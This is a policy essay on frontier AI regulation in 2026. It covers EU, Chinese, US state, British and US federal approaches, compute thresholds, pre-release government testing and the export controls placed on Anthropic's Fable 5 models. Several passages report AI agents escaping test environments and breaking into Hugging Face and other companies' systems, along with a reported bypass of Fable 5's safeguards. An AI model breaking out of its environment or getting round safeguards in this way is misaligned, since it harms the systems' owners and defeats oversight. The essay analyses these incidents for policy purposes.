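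In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about incidents in which AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments. In July more than 700 of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, which limits what a reporting duty can reveal.

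In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories make a related complaint that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so whether its duties cover an attack during a test depends partly on whether the model was already on sale.

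The EU acted faster against "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of real people into realistic nudes. DeepNude did this in 2019, but the Act passed five years later did not ban such apps. Around New Year 2026, users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women. Legislators then added a ban to a bill they were already negotiating, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the scandal.

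The EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes covers systems intended to make them, as well as systems that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission is taking comments on its guidelines until January 2027, so companies must obey the ban before the guidelines are final. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for acting quickly when the ban is this narrow.

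### What China's speed cost

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023. It took comments until 10 May and issued the final text with six other agencies in July. The measures took effect on 15 August.

Existing statutes let China's regulator make binding rules without a vote in the National People's Congress, the country's legislature. The regulator already ran a registry of algorithms, and its rules on synthetic images and voices had been in force since January. China could add chatbots to this system, while the EU had to build most of its own.

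Companies, academics and the public had one month to comment. No legislature held hearings, proposed amendments or voted, and the regulator did not have to defend its choices against an elected opposition.

Even this short consultation changed the rules. The draft required AI output to be true and accurate, which no language model developer could have guaranteed. It also gave developers three months to retrain a model so it would not repeat a forbidden answer. The final text requires effective measures to improve accuracy, drops the three-month deadline and exempts systems that companies do not offer to the public. These corrections were sensible, but a month is mainly long enough to raise problems that well-informed companies notice immediately. People who would discover a problem only through use had little chance to influence the text.

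Legislative scrutiny might have mattered more for the political content. The measures require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and many services must pass a security assessment before release, so the rules serve censorship as well as safety. They deal mostly with what chatbots tell the public and contain little about hacking or loss of control. China was therefore fast partly because it was regulating an easier problem than the one that worries governments in 2026.

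China's later rules cover services that imitate a human personality and form emotional bonds with users. The regulator published a draft in December 2025 that told providers to intervene when users became dependent and to hand the conversation to a person if a user threatened suicide. The rules took effect less than seven months later, on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the effective date approached. Disabling them may have protected vulnerable users, but it also took away a product that others presumably used without harm.

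California regulated companion chatbots sooner. A state senator introduced SB 243 in January 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. Even with hearings and votes, California took only about five months longer than the Chinese regulator to go from a draft to rules in effect. When a harm is narrow and most people recognise it, passing a law need not take much longer than issuing a decree.

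China still regulates AI mainly through such measures. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, noted that a comprehensive AI law had circulated in draft since 2023 and might pass in 2025. The legislature did not pass it that year, though it added an article on AI to the country's cybersecurity law.

### American states: a lighter law a year later

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, which the legislature adopted in 2026. Meanwhile, Congress was debating whether to override such laws.

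| Law | Outside audit | Ability to shut a model down | Deadline for reporting an incident | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Required | Required | 72 hours | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Optional | Not required | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Optional | Not required | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Signed, with duties from January 2027 |
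| Illinois SB 315 | Required | Not required | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Approved by mid-2026 |

All four require developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes. CSIS finds that the bills closest to what companies already did became law, while the most demanding ones failed. Legislators added an outside audit to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The RAISE Act lost a similar requirement after fierce industry opposition, but Illinois kept its audit requirement. Similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still pending in mid-2026.

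A law that requires what companies already do still has some use, because a company can abandon a voluntary promise when competition gets tougher. But SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for companies with revenues in the tens of billions.

In the year between California's two bills, no catastrophe occurred that SB 1047 would obviously have prevented. The state's expert report came out during that year and supported the disclosure and whistleblower rules in SB 53. The delay also avoided some bad drafting, since SB 1047 would have given companies duties over other people's modified versions of their models, which they could not always have controlled. But California spent 2025 without the disclosure rules that were the least burdensome part of both bills.

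The EU's law largely misses the catastrophic risk from models that developers use internally, including unreleased ones. California's SB 53 covers this risk by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of it.

California's definition of a reportable incident is narrower than the EU's. It concentrates on death, injury and catastrophes, and it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The EU's definition includes serious cybersecurity breaches that hurt nobody, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face seems to fit it better. A threshold of 50 casualties is far too high if legislators want reports to warn them early.

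### Britain: a testing institute without a statute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's launch. By then, no Western legislature had binding rules for frontier models in force. AISI tests models under agreements with their developers.

Legislation has been much slower. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek a law governing the developers of the most powerful models. Caputo expected a bill in 2025, but ministers did not introduce one that year. The government's list of AI measures in September 2026 contained no frontier AI bill either. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

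Britain therefore built expertise early but has been slow to give anyone the power to use it. Building expertise first is probably better than granting power first, given how much the FAA came to depend on Boeing. But AISI has no statutory right to test a model if the developer refuses, and it can't stop a release.

### How training compute became a poor measure

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, which many developers have used, would need about a month to perform that many.

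For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and the tokens counted here are those in its training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take just over the threshold.

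Using training compute to decide which models to regulate was reasonable in 2023. Models trained with more compute had fairly reliably been more capable, and a developer can calculate the compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Caputo adds that governments could monitor only the few companies able to buy enough chips.

The measure began to weaken almost immediately. On 12 September 2024, six weeks after the AI Act came into force and two weeks after California's legislature passed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-preview. This "reasoning" model writes out its working at length before it answers and generally does better on hard problems when it has more time.

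Writing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so the model in the example would need about 2 × 10^17 operations to write a million tokens of reasoning. That is one fifty-millionth of the legal threshold, and the law doesn't count these operations anyway, because it counts only computation done before the model goes into use. Yet Mythos Preview's results in AISI's hacking tests were still improving at 100 million tokens. A model that is harmless with a small token budget can therefore become dangerous with a larger one without changing its legal category.

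Caputo also doubted that the Act's phrase about cumulative training compute would cover the extra training that teaches a model to reason. This part of the criticism seems too strong, because the Act's introductory text counts all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning. SB 53 expressly counts reinforcement learning, the usual method for teaching a model to reason. But such training can add a lot of ability with little computation.

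DeepSeek's R1 is a good example. The Chinese company released this reasoning model in January 2025, and it roughly matched o1 on several math and programming tests. DeepSeek built it from a model that used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, training that earlier model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek later said the additional reasoning training cost only $294,000.

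Developers also keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, matching a model trained with 10^25 operations in December 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 operations by December 2026, less than a twentieth as many. Epoch's range for the halving time, five to 14 months, implies a reduction of anywhere from sixfold to 150-fold.

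A fixed threshold therefore misses small, efficient models, which can gain a dangerous ability without reaching it, and covers models well behind the frontier, because developers now use so much more computing power. According to CSIS, Epoch's public data in May 2026 included about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and three above 10^26. Raising the threshold would exclude outdated models, but it would also exclude more of the efficient ones.

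Those counts also show how little outsiders know about training compute. The three largest models were Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, and no Anthropic model was among them, although Anthropic's Mythos caused far more alarm. Anthropic may well have trained models above 10^26 operations, since developers rarely publish their training compute and Epoch has to estimate it. In December 2025, Anthropic published a plan for complying with SB 53, which uses the 10^26 threshold.

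The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo objects in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that only a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses the EU's threshold. This is less of a problem for companies that train their own models, because they know how many chips they used and for how long. It is a problem for companies that modify someone else's model and for regulators who have to check a developer's claim.

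The states did not find a better measure than training compute. Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 partly because smaller models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than those it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Because of that revenue limit, his objection applies more strongly to SB 53 than to the bill he vetoed.

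The first version of New York's bill tried to cover cheap models by including those made through distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Legislators later sensibly removed this provision because other methods can also produce small, powerful models.

Anton Leicht, a policy analyst, argues in *A Moving Target* that the EU based its rules first on single-purpose systems and then on how much training a model had received, and that the technology changed both times. He concludes that nobody knows enough to regulate AI comprehensively yet, though he supports disclosure rules and opposes a ban on state laws. The history of AI laws supports him on detailed rules, but it is weaker evidence against a threshold that only decides which developers must answer questions. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the best-known incidents of 2026, already had duties under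 the EU's rules, and the Commission's main difficulty was finding out what had happened. The Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, so a badly set threshold matters less than it does under the American laws.

### Whether the high-risk rules came too early

The 2026 Omnibus, the law that banned nudification apps, also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, and the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the amendments Parliament adopted in March 2026. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 for the original Act. The EU can evidently legislate quickly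 when there is a deadline and most governments agree, though an amendment is easier to write than a whole new system.

Duties for AI in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing were delayed by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts were delayed by a year, to August 2028.

The delay may permanently exempt some systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A company that starts selling a hiring program in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version for years without meeting the new requirements. The delay gives companies 16 more months to release systems that qualify for this exemption.

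Critics who think the law came too early can point to the text of the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which acknowledges that complying was a heavier burden than legislators had expected. Raposo argues that the problems lie in the law's design rather than its dates. The Act relies on technical standards that must work in hospitals, police stations and schools, and a standard that suits one may be nearly meaningless in another. If that is right, companies will face the same uncertainty in December 2027.

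The official reasons for the delay fit the other reading better. The Omnibus cites late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Laura Caroli, who worked on the Act for the European Parliament, considers the second cause more important. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (2025), she points out that companies can comply without official standards, but nobody can enforce the law without authorities, which the member states were responsible for creating. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a joint analysis by several campaign groups, argues that the Commission should have provided guidance, money and timely standards instead of reopening the law.

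The choice of which duties to delay also supports this reading. The postponed duties mostly concern uses that were already familiar in 2021, such as hiring and credit software. The duties for general-purpose models, where the technology changed most, began on time. If the main problem had been that legislators acted before they understood the technology, one would expect the general-purpose duties to have been delayed instead. The delay looks more like a failure to do work that was known to be needed, though the breadth of the Act made that work harder than necessary.

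On either reading, the rules may no longer fit when they apply. Caroli asked how the Commission could argue that AI moves too fast for regulators and also assume that the same rules would be relevant two years later. An employer that might have bought a program to score CVs in 2021 may instead, by December 2027, ask a general-purpose agent to find candidates, interview them and recommend one.

The Commission originally proposed that the duties could start earlier if standards were ready. Caroli warned that this would give companies, which help write the standards, a reason to delay them. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so delaying a standard no longer delays the duties unless the EU passes another law.

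## Government access before release and the Mythos case

The British and American governments began testing frontier models without waiting for a statute. Both rely on pre-release access, in which a developer lets a government body test a model before customers or the public can use it. AISI does this testing in Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does it in the United States.

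The American arrangement had its hardest test in June 2026. In the weeks before Anthropic released its new model, Fable 5, the US government helped test the model's safeguards. A few days after the release, the government barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic switched it off for everybody in response.

### How a pre-release test works

The developer first signs an agreement with the testing body. CAISI, then under a different name, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. No American or British statute requires a developer to sign.

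The developer then gives the testers access to the model, usually through a connection to its own computers rather than a copy of the model's files. NIST says developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards include training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and classifiers, separate programs that detect and block such requests. Testers can then see what the model could do for someone who stole it or got round its protections. They can also test the model with its safeguards in place to see how hard they are to get round. A developer may also save the testers time by sharing documents, such as its own test results and a description of the safeguards.

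Most tests concern abilities that worry national security officials, such as hacking and the design of biological or chemical weapons. The testers give the models questions and practical tasks, and try to defeat their safeguards. CAISI brings in specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, and its agreements allow tests on classified systems.

Methods for testing AI agents are less settled. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor points out in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that a test checking only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake the agent made while booking it.

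Testers usually have weeks rather than months to examine a model before release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. But hundreds of millions of people could use the model once it was on sale, and some of them would keep trying to get past the safeguards for months.

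The developer can use the test results to fix problems before release. Other agencies may also see them, but the public sees them only if the developer or the testing body publishes them. Officials can ask the developer to fix a fault, delay the release or let companies that run important software use the model first, but the agreements don't give them the power to require any of these steps.

### The record of CAISI and AISI

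By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but NIST doesn't say how many. AISI said in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 frontier models in two years. The two totals are hard to compare because CAISI may count several evaluations of one model.

Developers have acted on some of the findings. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws would have let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws when it tested the released version, so the early access was useful mainly because the testers already knew how the product worked. OpenAI also said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses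 in its safeguards against biological misuse.

These examples come from the developer, which had reason to publicise problems it had fixed quickly. They support the claim that government testers can find problems a capable company has missed, but they don't show how often a developer disagreed with a finding or released a model anyway.

Money and staff limit CAISI. It receives $10 million a year, the Associated Press reports, about an eighth of AISI's budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. In the autumn the government renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that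 this will let politics influence CAISSI's findings, while others think it could bring CAISSI more attention and money.

CAISI has also stopped publishing reports on how particular models perform. On 26 June 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about a reported order to stop publication and asked that it resume (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, because a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. But that doesn't justify publishing nothing, since AISI publishes results from its hacking tests without giving instructions. If no results are published, legislators who can't see the government's private findings have to rely mostly on what developers choose to disclose.

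Some of the office's work still appears through partners. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions it developed with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly two-thirds of the questions correctly. Models often answered even after recognising that the information could be misused. This research is useful, but a legislator would need a different kind of report to know whether a particular model is safe to release.

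AISI is better funded and more stable. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes AISI's role as more institutionalised than that of its American counterpart. But AISI, like its American counterpart, depends on the developer's consent.

### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Instead, it gave selected companies and agencies early access through its Project Glasswing programme so they could fix their software.

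According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, some of these companies warned the government that Mythos could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. The Trump administration had mostly opposed new AI rules until then, but it reportedly delayed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to more firms, partly because officials worried about a shortage of computing power.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Earlier in the year the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first time it had done this to an American company, and the two were fighting about it in court. Yet Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency (NSA), which does much of the government's electronic spying, to use Mythos against foreign targets. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a commentary from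 the British think tank Chatham House, reports both the dispute and the NSA work.

By early May the administration was considering whether to require clearance for new models before release. CAISI announced its three new agreements the day after this news came out, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead in AI, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

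Trump signed the order privately on 2 June. BGR calls the final version scaled back, but *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls it nearly identical to the May draft. Chatham House says lobbying had reportedly cut the period for government testing from 90 days to 30.

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary procedure:

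1. Agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

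The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, though many summaries describe them as coming before public release. A developer that followed the whole procedure might therefore wait considerably longer than 30 days to sell the model widely.

The order doesn't specify what happens if a model does badly, and it states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. It covers only hacking, so a model that posed a biological danger but no hacking danger would not qualify. The order doesn't name CAISI, which NIST had described a month earlier as industry's primary point of contact in the government. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cyber defence agency take the lead, with the Commerce Department consulted through the head of NIST.

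Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, says the order is voluntary in form but sets up a substantial system for reviewing models. Levi and colleagues point out that a developer faces no penalty for staying out but may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. That seems right, so companies have more reason to take part than the word "voluntary" suggests.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch its errors. There are also no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to a leading model is commercially valuable. The federation wants government-funded research centres to assess models independently and NIST to publish criteria for partners. The research centres would add time and expense,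 but publishing the criteria would cost very little. Publishing the test questions, however, could make the tests less reliable, because developers could train their models to do well on them.

### The export-control directive

Anthropic had meanwhile negotiated with the European Union for weeks, and in early June it offered the EU access to Mythos. It then released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a related model with weaker safeguards, to a smaller group.

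At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic suspended both models for all users that day because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check their nationality immediately. The EU lost its access within days of being offered it.

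Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Another company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), public reports said this gave access to the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing programs to exploit them.

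Officials also said they had tried a milder measure first. According to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), one told Axios that the administration had pressed Anthropic to pause the release and that the company had declined. Another blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If the warning was correct, every day of delay gave foreign intelligence services more time with a powerful weapon, so a government that believed it could not easily wait for a long technical review.

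Anthropic disputed the facts, saying that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It said the demonstration it reviewed involved a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other publicly available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them without anyone defeating a safeguard. According to Anthropic, nobody had shown it a bypass that led to harm, and no tester had found one that worked for a wide range of dangerous requests.

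Anthropic also objected to the standard, arguing that no developer could release a new frontier model if one narrow bypass justified a recall. It had said at launch that perfect safeguards were probably impossible and that it aimed to make bypasses narrow or expensive and to detect them quickly. It did not deny that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted that power to rest on a statute, with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

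The central disagreement was whether the bypass gave users abilities that other models did not already offer. Independent testers could have examined this before the government acted. CAISI later tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's account in the Free Press Journal. This finding favours Anthropic but rests on the company's own account, and the government did not publish the evidence it had acted on. The claim that Anthropic had refused to pause is also hard to assess without knowing what officials had told the company.

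The legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown explains that Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, but says there was no precedent for a control covering every foreign person in the world.

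### How the government lifted the controls

Anthropic's senior technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. The government wanted assurances that nobody could use the models to harm the United States, Reuters reported in Dawn. Three days later, the Office of Representative Liccardo asked Lutnick in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), what the new use of export controls meant for other AI companies. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

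On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5, but not from the controls on Fable 5. Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards but came back first because the government knew who would use it. Tech Policy Press called the decision to impose the controls a "frenzied process" and export controls a blunt tool.

OpenAI had a similar experience without a formal order. It had shown its new GPT-5.6 models to the government, and on 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would release them first to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a short-term step and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Leicht and Phillips-Robins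 write that the government barred the public release. OpenAI called it a request, but it had good reason to agree because the government had just restricted its main rival.

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

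Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This is an improvement, but it would not stop a determined user on its own. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic therefore also has to notice repeated attempts and close the accounts behind them. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* warned that the classifier might also block harmless requests.

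Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Only four weeks earlier, Trump's order had stated that it did not create any mandatory clearance of models. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because Lutnick acted under an export law rather than the order. But in practice, Anthropic could not sell Fable 5 until the government agreed.

### The August framework

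On 3 August a White House official said that the administration had finalised the voluntary tests, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The statement came two days after the order's deadline and days after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. The tests measure hacking ability. The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to discuss them the next day.

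The White House did not release its voluntary AI testing framework, the measures it would use or a starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

This makes the framework's performance since August very hard to judge. Outsiders cannot tell how many models have gone through it, whether any crossed the NSA's threshold, or whether a developer has changed a release because of the result. The framework may be working well, but Congress cannot assume so when it decides whether the voluntary approach is enough. Its members could reasonably ask for this information, in a closed session if necessary.

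The administration has since added more voluntary measures and changed who is in charge. In September Trump asked leading companies to police themselves under a safety pact. He then put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The Associated Press (AP) reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and campaign group, told the AP that treating safety mainly as a national security matter favours secrecy and neglects consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

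### What early access achieved

Early access gave some defenders time to repair their software before others could use Mythos to attack it. Anthropic organised most of this access through Project Glasswing, and it would probably have happened without CAISI. Government testing contributed more to the safeguards than to this head start. Because of the testing, the Commerce Department also had people in June who already knew Anthropic's models and could help check the new classifier. Without them, the controls might have lasted longer than 18 days.

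Access before release did not give the government a plan for responding to a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Officials had helped to test the safeguards and must have expected that somebody would eventually find a weakness, since Anthropic said so publicly. Yet they had not agreed with Anthropic how serious a weakness would have to be to require a response, who would verify it, or what the response would be. Even after the controls ended, there was no shared standard for judging the severity of a bypass, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were working on one.

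An earlier test could have shown officials how to respond to bypasses in general, though not to the particular one they were warned about after the release. Aviation regulators don't know which part will fail next either, but they know in advance who can ground an aircraft and what evidence that person needs.

The government's testers also had no authority to act, while the officials who acted used a power designed for another purpose:

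| Arrangement | Can officials demand to test a model? | Can they stop people using it? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | No | No |
| AISI agreements | No | No |
| Framework under the June order | No | No |
| Export-control directive | No | Yes, for foreign nationals |
| EU AI Act, since August 2026 | Yes | Yes, within the EU |

The directive was poorly targeted because it applied to foreigners. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to tell American users from foreign ones. It also cut off foreign cyber defenders and the government institutes of allied countries, whom Chatham House considers important for preparing for a cross-border crisis. A power to suspend only the feature that caused concern, or to require a fix within days, would have done less damage.

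### Approving models like medicines

Some officials wanted to go much further than voluntary testing. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for a system like the FDA's, in which developers would have to prove a model safe before releasing it.

Drug-style approval is attractive because doubt about a model's safety would delay its release. Under the present system, a developer can release a model unless the government finds both a reason and a power to stop it. The FDA officer who refused to approve thalidomide, by contrast, did not first have to prove that it caused birth defects. The developer would also have to produce the evidence, which matters because it knows more about the model than the regulator does. It could no longer refuse testing, and the government would not have to improvise at short notice.

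Leicht and Phillips-Robins reply that even supporters of regulation think a licensing system could stifle innovation and hurt American companies in competition with China. They worry particularly about a system with unknown standards and disputed legal authority, in which good relations with the government might matter as much as safety. That criticism fits what happened to Anthropic better than it fits Hassett's proposal, since a statute could specify the standards and let developers appeal.

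Defining what a developer would have to prove is harder, because a frontier model has millions of uses and nobody can test them all. If "safe" meant that nobody could get around the safeguards, no model would pass, by Anthropic's own account. The standard would have to be more like the one for medicines, which the FDA approves despite known side effects. Someone would then have to weigh a small chance of a serious cyberattack against the benefits to everyone else, and there is no agreed way to do that.

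Reviewing models before release could also take too long. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new medicine in about ten months. A review that long could hold back an American frontier model until foreign open-weight models with similar hacking ability were free to download. A 30-day review would avoid most of this problem, but it would need many more testers than CAISI has.

Lawmakers have options besides approval and voluntary testing. A statute could require a developer to notify the government before releasing a model, then allow the release after, say, 30 days unless the regulator objected. The 1938 drug law worked this way, with a 60-day period. The weakness is that an overworked regulator lets models through by doing nothing. Alternatively, a statute could leave releases unrestricted but give a named agency the power to withdraw a model on stated evidence, which is closer to what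 Anthropic asked for. That power would have been more useful in June than approval, because officials received the warning after the release. It would not work for an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw one after release.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins would start with voluntary reviews through CAISI, expand its staff and develop tests for open-weight models. They expect Congress to legislate after that, but doubt it will pass a major AI bill in 2026. This order makes sense because a licensing system without enough testers would either approve models on trust or delay them needlessly. But more testers would not have changed much in June unless someone had also decided in advance how to act on their findings.

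### Models that stay inside the company

All these proposals leave out models that a developer does not intend to release. The June order's 30 days are counted back from release to trusted partners, so a model that a company uses only internally never has to enter the process.

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 January and lets its own engineers use it at once. It gives the government access on 1 May and its partners access on 31 May, then sells the model to the public from 1 July. Officials would see the model two months before the public, but four months after the developer started using it. In those four months, a spy could have stolen the model, or the model could have damaged other companies' systems during a test or helped build a more capable successor.

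Such damage has already occurred. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, not while working for a customer. Chatham House points out that restricting releases also does nothing to slow the development of more capable models. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think that some of the most serious future risks may come from internal use.

Existing arrangements apply to some of these models. CAISI has tested some that remain unreleased, the June order lets a developer consult the government while a model is still under development, and California's SB 53 covers internal use. The directive of 12 June went furthest in restricting use inside a company, barring Anthropic's own foreign employees from using its models. But it barred them because of their nationality, and an American employee could have caused the same accident.

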